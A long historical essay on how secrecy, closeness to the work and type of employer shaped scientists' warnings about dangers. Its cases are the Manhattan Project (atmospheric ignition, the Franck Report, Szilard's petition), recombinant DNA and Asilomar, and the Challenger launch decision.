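In 1942, at a small meeting of physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. The heat might make pairs of nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing enough energy to fuse others until the whole atmosphere had burned. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes an interview with Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. Bethe recalled that Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct Los Alamos, took the question to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says Compton drove Oppenheimer to a lake where they could talk in private. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely, and Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

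Compton may have been harder to reassure. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported him as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe replied that she had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was impossible. AI Impacts points out that Compton never disputed Buck's version, though he lived for three more years. If she was right, he set an acceptable risk of extinction for everyone alive, and only a few people knew the question had come up. However, one of the scientists complained that a document in Washington mentioned the risk and that officials there kept asking about it.

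AI Impacts also states that the public knew nothing of the risk until many years later. The public did not learn of the wartime discussions until then, but it had heard of the possible danger by March 1946. That month, Bethe (1946) referred in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to "much public discussion" of whether a bomb could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Others worried about the sea, because the Navy was planning test explosions there. Bethe explained that the air around a bomb reaches about a million degrees, whereas fusion is extremely slow even at the 20 million degrees at the center of a star. The heat would also escape from such a small volume long before a reaction could sustain itself. He did not mention that he had worked on the same problem in 1942.

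Outsiders were therefore discussing the danger within about seven months of Hiroshima. Unless someone from the project gave them the idea, this suggests that secrecy had held them back more than the difficulty of the physics had. Like Walter Wagner with the Brookhaven collider, they could raise the question as soon as they knew the bomb existed, though they could not answer it. When Percy Bridgman, a Nobel prizewinner in another branch of physics, wrote to Bethe in 1946 about the underwater test, he admitted that he knew little about nuclear reactions. He thought an outsider would find the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe very weak.

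The insiders were almost certainly right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* calls the analysis by Emil Konopinski and his colleagues a fairly definitive refutation, although they wrote that further work was highly desirable. But their surviving paper dates from August 1946, a year after the first test, and few people outside the project could have checked the wartime calculations.

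### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, joined the project because he feared a German bomb. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that Leslie Groves, the general in charge, said over dinner in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to go home.

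The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could easily disprove its account of his conversations, but he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, which made him vulnerable. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

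In Hirschman's terms, Rotblat chose exit, but the Army denied him voice. Colleagues who had joined for the same reason could not learn that he thought it no longer applied. Wellerstein (2012) reports in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* that the story became public only when Rotblat wrote about it in 1985. Wellerstein also reports the biographer Andrew Brown's view that the British had their own reasons to remove Rotblat. Rotblat had refused to become a British or American citizen, and Groves was quarrelling with the British about foreign scientists. Rotblat warned readers that he had left personal matters out of his account, so his motives were probably more mixed than the usual story suggests.

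In a comment on Wellerstein's post, Stan Norris adds that Groves tried to limit how many people heard about the German failure so that the scientists would keep working. If so, secrecy affected how insiders judged the project as well as whether they spoke, because it kept them from learning the fact most likely to change their minds.

### Warnings addressed to the government

The people who did object wrote to those in power or went to see them. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, to share the technology with other countries, including the Soviet Union, as a basis for controlling it. Churchill angrily refused. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that Einstein then suggested that he and Bohr tell leading scientists abroad, but Bohr thought they should obey the security rules.

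In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum warning Roosevelt that an enemy could one day smuggle atomic bombs into American cities by truck. Einstein wrote to the president asking him to meet Szilard, but Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then took the memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's secretary of state, who thought the bomb would make the Russians easier to manage.

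On 11 June, seven scientists in Chicago, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, finished a report for the government. They described themselves as a small group aware of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They expected other countries to have bombs within ten years, and argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control harder. They wanted the United States to show the bomb's power in an uninhabited place first. Ten days earlier, the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, had recommended using it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Byers infers from the report that Franck's group did not know about this recommendation, which was secret.

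*The Franck Report* (2017), by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes what happened when Franck took the original report to Washington. An aide falsely told him that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was away, so he left it with an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that it did not consider the lives the bomb would probably save. On 16 June a scientific panel of Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence concluded that there was no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Stimson may never have seen the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of it, later compared the experience to living behind a soundproof wall.

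Szilard then tried a petition on moral grounds. In the 3 July version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), he asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war. He softened the demand to win more support, and in the final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he asked Truman not to use them unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them.

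Szilard sent the petition to other sites with a covering letter (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). In it he wrote that the public's ignorance increased the scientists' responsibility, because only they could form an opinion, and he assured them that they risked only the displeasure of some people in charge. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* shows that on the same day Groves was looking for evidence against him and wrote to a scientific adviser of Churchill's who had once employed Szilard. Army agents, whom Szilard sometimes invited in for coffee, had already followed him for years without finding anything.

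Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels, and so through people who opposed it. Gest traces its route in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. Szilard gave it to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July, and Groves had it delivered to Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before Hiroshima. An assistant put it in a secret file. Gest writes in one place that Stimson was still in Europe and in another that he had returned on 30 July. If he had returned, his absence does not explain why nobody showed him the petition. A 1946 War Department memorandum instead gives as reasons that the authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had had their say through the scientific panel, which had rejected the Franck Report's advice.

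The objector who did reach Truman was an official, Ralph Bard, under secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee. Bard disagreed with using the bomb without warning, and his rank got him an interview at the White House. Truman assured him that he had considered the matter of an invasion carefully, and the decision didn't change.

### How many people signed

Published counts of the petition's signatures range from 18 to more than 150, mainly because Szilard circulated several versions at more than one site. Gest, who had signed as a young chemist at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, tried to establish the correct number from records in the National Archives after he saw an exhibition that mentioned only 70 signers.

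| Signatures | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 59 | Chicago, version of 3 July, which Szilard never submitted |
| 18 | Version of 13 July |
| 67 | Chicago, version of 17 July, according to both Szilard at the time and Gest |
| 68 | Chicago, on the copy that Szilard got back in 1957 |
| 70 | Chicago, version of 17 July, according to the archive's exhibition and a published list of names |
| 67 | Oak Ridge, according to Gest |
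| 88 | Oak Ridge, according to a 1984 book by Peter Wyden; Gest found only 67 |
| About 152 | Gest's total: 18 + 67 + 67 |

Counts of the Chicago signers differ slightly, at 67 or 70, but the difference hardly matters. It is a more serious mistake to use either number for the whole project, because that leaves out Oak Ridge. The 152 signers also did not all endorse the same text. The Oak Ridge signers asked for a demonstration and an opportunity for Japan to surrender before the government used the bomb "without restriction", which was a milder request than Szilard's original.

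The published list also gives job titles, and 20 of the 70 Chicago signers were junior chemists, junior physicists or research assistants. Only two of the seven members of Franck's committee, Szilard and J. J. Nickson, are on it, so even people who had criticised the plan in a report to the government did not always sign a petition to the president. After the war somebody drew up two lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the names, reasonably suspects the purpose was retaliation, though the lists alone do not prove it.

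### Why Chicago objected and Los Alamos did not

Scientists at Chicago and Los Alamos worked under the same secrecy and the same commander, General Leslie Groves, yet organised dissent arose mainly in Chicago, so something other than secrecy must explain the difference.

Byers points to a difference in workload between Chicago and Los Alamos. By 1944 the Chicago laboratory had largely solved its main problems, and its staff began to discuss what nuclear energy would mean after the war, while Los Alamos was hurrying to assemble the bombs. Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, said shortly before his death that in the race against the clock he forgot to think about why he had joined. By his own account, then, he kept quiet because he had stopped asking whether the project was still justified, not because he was afraid to speak.

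A heavy workload better explains why nobody at Los Alamos wrote a report than why nobody signed a petition, which takes a few minutes. When Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed, they most often cited curiosity rather than lack of time. They wanted to see whether their calculations would prove correct, and to leave any debate until after the test. Others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work, but he could not discuss the issue once he had asked to leave, and he collected some of these explanations much later.

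Some evidence about opinion in Chicago comes from a poll that Compton suggested in July 1945. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes:

- 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective.
- 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan, then a new opportunity to surrender before full use.
- 26% wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then the same opportunity.
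- 11% wanted a public demonstration but no military use.
- 2% wanted to keep the weapon secret and not use it in the war.

Nichols added the first two groups and later wrote that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. Adding the second and third groups gives 72% for a demonstration first. Both totals include the same 69 people, who may have disagreed about what a "military demonstration" was. Still, 85% chose something other than the most effective military use, so the dissent was not confined to a few activists. Neither Gest nor Byers reports a similar poll at Los Alamos, so it is unclear whether people there held different opinions or only expressed them less.

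The leadership mattered. Teller considered circulating the petition at Los Alamos but decided against it. He later said that Oppenheimer had told him scientists had no business meddling in political pressure, and that he was ashamed of having listened, according to the museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). But he gave Szilard other reasons in July 1945, in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (Teller, 1945). He wrote that nobody could outlaw a single weapon, and that using the bomb in combat might help to convince people that another war would be fatal. He also thought that building the bomb gave scientists no special right to decide its use, and that the government should lift the secrecy so that the public could decide. The letter is better evidence of what he thought at the time, although he may not have wanted to mention Oppenheimer's advice in it. Wyden's stronger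 claim, that Oppenheimer banned the petition, seems to be wrong, since Gest found only that Oppenheimer had dissuaded Teller.

Oppenheimer also discouraged dissent without trying to, because people trusted him. The physicist Rudolf Peierls recalled that scientists at Los Alamos knew Oppenheimer was in touch with the government, and expected that he would explain matters well and that reasonable leaders would decide responsibly. Peierls later thought they had been too optimistic. In Chicago, Compton disagreed with the dissenters, but he forwarded their papers and had their opinions counted.

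Another explanation for the silence is that compartmentalisation kept people from sharing what they knew. Groves wanted each worker to know only what the job required, and many people on the project could hardly object to the bomb because they did not know they were making one. This explains silence across the project as a whole but not at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer and others resisted the policy and kept discussion fairly open, as Truthout's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* notes. In Chicago the Army ordered scientists to discuss the bomb's implications only in twos and threes, so they scheduled meetings in a small room with a large anteroom and talked in the anteroom while they "waited". The rules still made it harder to organise. John Simpson, one of the younger physicists, did not know at first that Szilard and Franck were discussing the same questions.

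The barriers between sites probably did more to limit support for the protests. The Army stopped telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos before the first test, and most people at Los Alamos never heard of the Franck Report or the petition. Lilli Hornig, a chemist there who did hear of the petition, liked the idea but believed the military had already made up its mind. At Oak Ridge, where the physicist Eugene Wigner brought a copy, it quickly gathered signatures until the military stopped it from circulating, saying that it implied the bomb was nearly ready. Oak Ridge scientists had already formed an association to discuss atomic weapons, but the speed of the response suggests that much of the difference between the sites came from whether people were shown a petition.

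Szilard's location also mattered, because the Army distrusted him and never cleared him to go to Los Alamos, which kept the most persistent critic in Chicago. He was not the only cause of the protest there, since Simpson and his friends had begun their seminars independently. There were too few sites to measure how much each influence contributed. The evidence best fits the explanation that the deadline kept people at Los Alamos from starting their own protest, while Oppenheimer's influence and the barriers between sites kept them from joining Chicago's.

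### Speaking openly after Hiroshima

On 9 August 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, Nichols told Oak Ridge residents to reveal nothing beyond the official releases. But the government soon published Smyth's history, and the scientists no longer had to hide the bomb's existence. The Franck Report group formed the basis of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose founding the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History dates to September. In October, Rabinowitch and Simpson argued in *Life* magazine that scientists had a moral duty to warn the public and policymakers about nuclear weapons.

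This public warning came too late to affect the bombing of Japan but early in the arms race, since the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949. Its timing suggests that many of the scientists had been willing to speak all along and that secrecy had kept their concerns inside the project. Los Alamos scientists joined in too. When Bethe reassured readers about the atmosphere in March 1946, he added that the overwhelming problem was international control of the bomb. However, the deadline at Los Alamos and the strictest secrecy had ended at almost the same time, so this does not show which one had kept people there quiet.

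The authorities disclosed the existence of the bomb before they released the record of wartime dissent. Rabinowitch asked in January 1946 for permission to publish the Franck Report, and a censored version appeared that May. Szilard had tried to release his petition soon after the bombings, but Groves wanted it classified as secret. Szilard insisted that it contained nothing secret and demanded a written explanation. An officer replied in a three-page letter, stamped "Secret", that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The government did not declassify the petition until 1958.

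## Closeness to the work and the judgement of risk

Paul Berg's laboratory needed no secret information to see the danger of putting tumour-virus genes into gut bacteria, but it was Robert Pollack, who worked elsewhere, who pointed it out in 1971. Pollack had the right training, but he thought his position mattered more. In an interview that Grace reproduces, he said that at Cold Spring Harbor he knew exactly what the new techniques could do but had no need to use them himself, so he could worry without threatening his own career. He thought that if he had been using them, he would probably have found reasons not to worry. He described "a shade" that comes over people's eyes when a problem affects their own work, and he had seen it in himself as well as in others.

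If Pollack is right, closeness to the work gives people both the knowledge to recognise a hazard and a stake in not recognising it. The person most likely to warn would then be someone in the field who follows the work closely but doesn't do it. The stake Pollack described affects people's judgement of the danger, before they need any courage to speak up. Protecting people from dismissal would therefore not produce a warning from someone who has already explained the danger away.

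### Other people's experiments

Berg noticed the same thing among his colleagues. He wrote in 2008 that scientists had often admitted the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. In an earlier interview he said more bluntly that everybody wanted to draw a circle around their own work, declare it pure and have somebody else's banned. James Watson said the rule among the participants was that your own experimental system was safe, but there was no reason to assume that your neighbour's was.

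Grace names Maxine Singer as a third witness and quotes her view that younger scientists were more likely to raise broad social questions, except for those doing the research under discussion. This differs slightly from the other two remarks and is arguably better evidence about warnings, because it concerns who spoke up and not just what people believed. Watson's remark deserves some suspicion because he came to regard the precautions as a mistake, which gave him a reason to make the people who urged caution look self-serving.

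A more charitable explanation is that people know more about their own experiments. A biologist knows which strain she uses and how she disposes of it, but may know little more than the title of the project next door. If all the experiments were safe, as they seem to have been, everyone was right about their own work and too worried about everyone else's. Grace doubts that this explains the whole pattern, because well-informed experts should have been able to settle such differences quickly by talking.

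A better objection is that the researchers' extra knowledge was mostly about genes rather than infection, so Berg's early confidence can't have rested on better information about the risk. His own recollection also sounds more like Pollack's account. He was annoyed by the call and came up with counterarguments, and he relented only after consulting colleagues, most of whom also disliked the experiment.

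Some people with a stake did take the danger seriously. Janet Mertz thought she had the start of a really good thesis project, but she gave it up within about a week of hearing Pollack's objection because even a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance was more than she wanted to be responsible for. Her case partly fits Pollack's account, since she had not seen the problem until someone else raised it. Andrew Lewis's case doesn't fit it at all. Lewis, a virologist, was worried about hybrid viruses he had found himself, and he tried to put conditions on sharing them.

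The number of people of each kind also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a field has 20 laboratories of 10 people each. Any one experiment then has 10 project insiders and 190 field insiders. If all 200 were equally likely to warn, a field insider would be first 95% of the time, even if nobody's judgement were clouded. If only one field insider in 20 hears about the experiment, the first warning is about equally likely to come from either group. Pollack's call therefore can't show by itself that closeness distorts judgement, but it does show how much depends on field insiders hearing the details.

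### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie came to a different view of closeness by studying nuclear missiles. His *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) draws on 140 interviews to explain how people came to believe that missiles would hit their targets. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that people do not simply trust a technology more, or fear it less, the closer they are to it.

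The people who produce the measurements of a technology are quite uncertain about it, because they know how the measurements could be wrong. Uncertainty is lower among people who are committed to the technology and use the results without producing them. It rises again among people who are alienated from the institutions behind the technology or who prefer a rival to it. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, was in this last group. He favoured bombers and argued that nobody had rigorously tested the missiles.

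Climate scientists sometimes express the doubt found among people closest to the work. Katharine Hayhoe of Texas Tech University told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Behind the climate hype*, that "the more you know about models, the less you trust them". She still relies on the models, so an insider's doubt is not necessarily a warning.

MacKenzie's trough appears to contradict Pollack, because its producers of knowledge are doubtful, whereas the people doing the recombinant DNA experiments were confident. The contradiction is smaller if we consider what each group produced knowledge about. Missile engineers measured the errors that were in dispute. Berg's group produced knowledge about genes but relied on other people's knowledge about the risk of infection, which puts them in MacKenzie's confident middle. On this reading, working closely with the evidence about a hazard makes people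 more doubtful, while having a stake in the project's success makes them less so, and many people are in both positions.

A reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), objects that the graph's horizontal axis measures more than one thing. Goldwater's doubts had as much to do with his politics as with his distance from the laboratory. Myanna Lahsen found two further problems with the graph when she observed and interviewed climate modellers. Several groups contributed to each model, so it was hard to tell producers of knowledge from users. The modellers were also sometimes worse than users at spotting a model's shortcomings, which is close to what Pollack said about himself.

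### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. A primary rubber O-ring, with a secondary one behind it, sealed each joint, but cold rubber is slow to fill a gap. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, compared using cold O-rings to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

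The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the day before the launch from testimony. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight gas had blown past the primary seals and left black soot. Thiokol's engineers met that afternoon, and in a teleconference that evening their vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F.

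Officials at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected. George Hardy said that he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. The engineers' data were open to challenge, since a flight at 75°F had also shown some soot. When asked, Boisjoly said he couldn't quantify his concern.

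Thiokol then asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot again, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers. Both stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision, and Thiokol went back on the line to recommend launching. When a NASA official asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

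The division between engineers and managers looks like MacKenzie's trough, but Lund's behaviour does not fit it well, because he was no further from the evidence on the seals after the half-hour break than before it. His role and the burden of proof had changed. He told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that on this night it slipped into trying to prove that the motor would fail. The engineers could not prove that, because the seals had held before.

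These warnings all stayed internal and did not get far even within NASA. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle office at Marshall, decided not to report the matter to his superiors. Late that night, Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager above them, about the weather where ships would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. The Presidential Commission concluded that the people who approved the launch would very probably have stopped it had they known all the facts. William Lucas, Marshall's director, said he would have objected if he had known how many engineers were opposed, though he said this while explaining his conduct after seven people had died.

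Boisjoly did not go over his managers' heads. He testified that managers had a right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide, so there was no point in doing more. After the accident, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Commission about the teleconference, according to the Online Ethics Center. Boisjoly had written to Lund about the seals as early as July 1985, six months before the launch, but the public learned of his concern only after it.

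### What 24 successful flights could prove

Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, asked people how likely a shuttle was to be lost. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports answers ranging from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher risks and the managers the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

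The managers relied on past success, and 24 shuttle flights had succeeded before *Challenger*'s last. If the chance of losing a shuttle is *p*, and flights are independent, the probability of 24 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>24</sup>. This is 79% if *p* is 1 in 100, the engineers' figure, and 99.98% if it is 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure. The 24 successes therefore favoured the managers' figure by a factor of less than 1.3, while a single loss favoured the engineers' figure by a factor of 1,000. By the time the programme ended in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

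Feynman also collected estimates for the main engines alone, and these fit the trough less neatly.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure from the main engines |
|---|---|
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made them | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Managers were again the most confident. But the engineers who made the engines thought them about 30 times safer than Marshall's engineers did, and the independent engineer was the most worried of all. Pollack would have expected this pattern. The independent engineer may still have been wrong. The main engines never destroyed a shuttle, and if his estimate was right, the chance of 135 flights without such a loss was between 7% and 26%. Engineers improved the engines over the years, however, so the later record is weaker evidence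 about the engines of 1986. Feynman's sample was also tiny, and he got some of the figures in informal conversations.

### How damage came to seem normal

Feynman thought managers had gradually fooled themselves. Hot gas had eroded some O-rings by a third of their radius, and in an experiment a ring failed only when cut about three times as deep. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it stays up.

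The sociologist Diane Vaughan extended this criticism to the engineers in her 1996 book on the launch decision. On her account, the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters examined each new sign of damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. The damage they had accepted then became the standard for judging the next anomaly. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Under pressure of money and schedule, they made these decisions openly and within the rules as they understood them, so no single decision looked reckless to them.

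The testimony supports her account of the engineers. The chart Boisjoly presented that night included the reasons for continuing to fly with imperfect seals, and he called part of it his "comfort basis" under normal conditions. In July 1985, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches because of the erosion, but he waived it for six flights in a row. Boisjoly had become worried enough to write his memorandum that month, so the engineers had not simply got used to the damage. But they came to oppose a particular launch because the temperature was outside the range they had seen.

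This suggests that closeness to the work has limits as a way to judge risk. People who live with a defect may accept it as it slowly worsens, then object sharply when conditions change. A newcomer might have asked much earlier why the rings eroded at all.

Hindsight makes the case look simpler than it was. Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch, whose account The Society Pages summarises, note that engineers had doubts about many shuttle components, and they think it wrong to judge those engineers by a standard of absolute certainty. If engineers had some doubt about nearly every part, managers would have had trouble telling which doubt should stop a launch. This is a fair defence of the earlier flights but a weaker one of the last, when the manufacturer's engineers had named the part and given a temperature.

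### Reporting a friend and reporting a boss

People close to the work are usually also close to the people who do it, and this may affect whether they speak up when worried. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) combined 22 experiments with 4,316 participants. An earlier review had unexpectedly found that people were more willing to report a wrongdoer who was close to them. Batolas and colleagues suspected that the review had mixed up psychological and hierarchical closeness.

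They measured effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If people rate their willingness to report on a seven-point scale and the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a *d* of −0.46 means one group's average is about 0.7 points lower than the other's.

People were less willing to report someone they were psychologically close to, such as a friend or close colleague. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person asked about a distant colleague would be more willing to report than a random person asked about a close one about 63% of the time. Closeness in rank had the opposite effect, with a *d* of 0.34. People were more willing to report a peer than a superior, and on the same assumption, a random person asked about a peer would be the more willing of the two about 60% of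 the time. The overall figure of −0.21 means little because it averages two effects with opposite signs.

The results for rank were consistent across experiments, but those for psychological closeness varied widely. In one experiment, a team leader had asked Chinese software engineers to hide a failing project from senior management, and they were much less willing to report it if they were close to him (*d* = −0.61). The effect was small (*d* = −0.12) in another, where a colleague had exaggerated how well a device detected cancer in children. Perhaps loyalty matters less when lives are at stake, though two experiments with different participants can't establish that.

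Most of the participants read about an imaginary colleague and said what they would do. They had no friendship to lose and no boss who could punish them. Their answers show whether closeness makes people more or less willing to report someone, but not how many would actually do it. The scenarios also included a wrongdoer and usually made the offence clear, so participants didn't have to notice a hazard or judge whether it was serious. Berg had done nothing wrong, and Pollack was objecting to an experiment, not reporting a person.

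With those limits, the findings help explain why a field insider may find it easier to speak. Boisjoly had to contradict superiors he worked with, while Pollack telephoned a professor at another institution who had no authority over him. But Pollack could call only because he had heard about the experiment. On the evening of 27 January, engineers outside NASA and its contractors had no way of knowing that there was anything to object to.

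## University scientists and company scientists

Robert Pollack worked for a non-profit laboratory, Maxine Singer for a government institute and Paul Berg for a university when they raised concerns about recombinant DNA. Roger Boisjoly worked for a company, and the public learned of his concerns only after seven people had died. Such cases do not establish that academics warn about dangerous technologies while company employees do not.

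The type of employer could well affect whether scientists warn of danger. But companies also tend to keep their work secret, and the hazard is often something they sell, so a company scientist's silence could be due to the type of employer, the secrecy, or a stake in the hazard. Separating these explanations requires cases where a university kept secrets, a company let its scientists publish, or a scientist had a stake in the hazard without working for a company.

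### What Berg claimed

Berg's claim in his 2008 *Nature* essay is narrower than the generalisation it might be cited to support. In a passage Grace reproduces, he wrote that the lesson of Asilomar for all of science is that scientists from publicly funded institutions should find common cause with the wider public, as early as possible, about how to regulate a new technology. Once company scientists dominate the research, he added, "it will simply be too late". This advice concerns when to regulate and leaves open whether company scientists would warn anyone.

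According to Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*, he wrote elsewhere in the essay that most scientists working on recombinant DNA in the 1970s belonged to public institutions, and so could get together and voice their opinions. He thought that economic self-interest now complicated many issues in science.

Berg therefore made one claim about who can speak and another about when speaking still does any good, and either could be true without the other. For example, company scientists might warn as often as academics do, but only after their employers have invested too heavily for the warnings to matter.

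Berg's recollections suggest a simpler reason why no company scientist warned about recombinant DNA first, which is that companies had hardly any project insiders in 1973. He told Grace in an interview that industry was far behind the universities, and that for the first five or ten years most corporate laboratories employed nobody who understood the technique. His department ran a programme to teach it to company scientists. Eli Lilly did send someone to Asilomar, because it was the main producer of insulin, which bacteria might one day make.

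University scientists also had their own interests. In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, critics of Berg's essay object that the people who wrote the Asilomar recommendations stood to gain most from permissive rules. The conference did not discuss patents or what would happen when production moved from the laboratory to the factory. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

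### How an employer can affect a warning

A company usually owns its employees' results and can decide not to publish them, whereas a university normally leaves that decision to the scientist. Company employees also tend to owe their employer confidentiality, often even after they leave. Someone who resigns leaves the data behind but keeps the knowledge, and confidentiality governs how much of it they can share.

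An employer's interest in profit can influence research before anyone has a danger to report. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* cites internal documents from 1959 to 1971 which show that the sugar industry paid for research into a vaccine against tooth decay and into enzymes that break up plaque. This drew attention away from eating less sugar. Nobody had to silence the scientists, because they were working on a different question. The same article mentions drug companies that misrepresented or concealed trial results, which is closer to what people usually mean when they say companies suppress warnings.

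Universities and companies can both dismiss employees, although a professor with a permanent post is harder to remove than a company engineer. University scientists also need money for research, and some of it comes from industry. *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained* argues that when independent funding is scarce, scientists may make naive or opportunistic compromises with companies that want particular results. A university chemist with an industry grant may have some of the same reasons to stay silent as a company chemist.

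Finally, companies and universities may attract different people. Those who distrust an industry are unlikely to apply for jobs in it, so a company's staff could be quiet without any pressure from the company. Interviews with synthetic biologists in Australia, reported in *"Open science" meets commercial realities*, provide a little evidence that the job itself changes attitudes. One scientist, who worked for both a university and a start-up, said it was almost as if two interviews were necessary. Another accepted that companies should keep control of their methods but said that their own answer, as an academic, would be that everything should be free.

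The same person can therefore hold different views in different roles, which hiring cannot explain. But these scientists were talking about sharing results, and not minding a company's patents is very different from keeping quiet about a danger.

### Gene cloning before and after Genentech

The history of recombinant DNA is close to a natural experiment on how commerce affects warnings. Academics developed the technology and warned about it, and within a few years some of them were founding companies. If commerce discourages warnings, they should have become rarer after that.

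The end of the "before" period is hard to date exactly. In May 1974 Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read in the *New York Times* that researchers had put a frog gene into bacteria. He persuaded a hesitant Stanley Cohen to seek a patent. According to Yi, Cohen submitted his invention disclosure on 24 June, a month before *Science* published the letter calling for a moratorium, which he and Herbert Boyer signed. Stanford filed the patent application that November, three months before the second Asilomar conference.

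Berg already knew about the application. John Morrow, his graduate student and the first author of the frog paper, wrote to him about it in January 1975. Stanford's lawyer had asked Morrow to confirm that he was not an inventor, and Morrow refused. Morrow also wanted to know how anyone could patent work that the NIH had largely paid for. Yi cites the historian Matthew Cobb's view that Berg feared publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety. At the conference, where the scientists had met to discuss safety openly, the microbiologist Robert Helling asked Cohen about the application, and Cohen refused to discuss it.

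Stanford defended the patent partly on safety grounds. In June 1976 Cohen told a symposium that the university would require licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. Reimers had made a more modest claim in 1974, when he wrote that the main safeguard against misuse was responsible conduct by scientists, not patent rights.

Boyer founded Genentech with Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, in April 1976. University scientists kept warning of the dangers. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* reports that American debate from about 1975 to 1977 moved towards regulation and the autonomy of science, but that worry about an accidental release of dangerous microbes grew. Some warnings came from people criticising their own universities. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, describes the dispute over Harvard's planned laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments. Carroll Williams,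 a biology professor, said he would move his offices if Harvard built it, and his colleague Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors might become infected.

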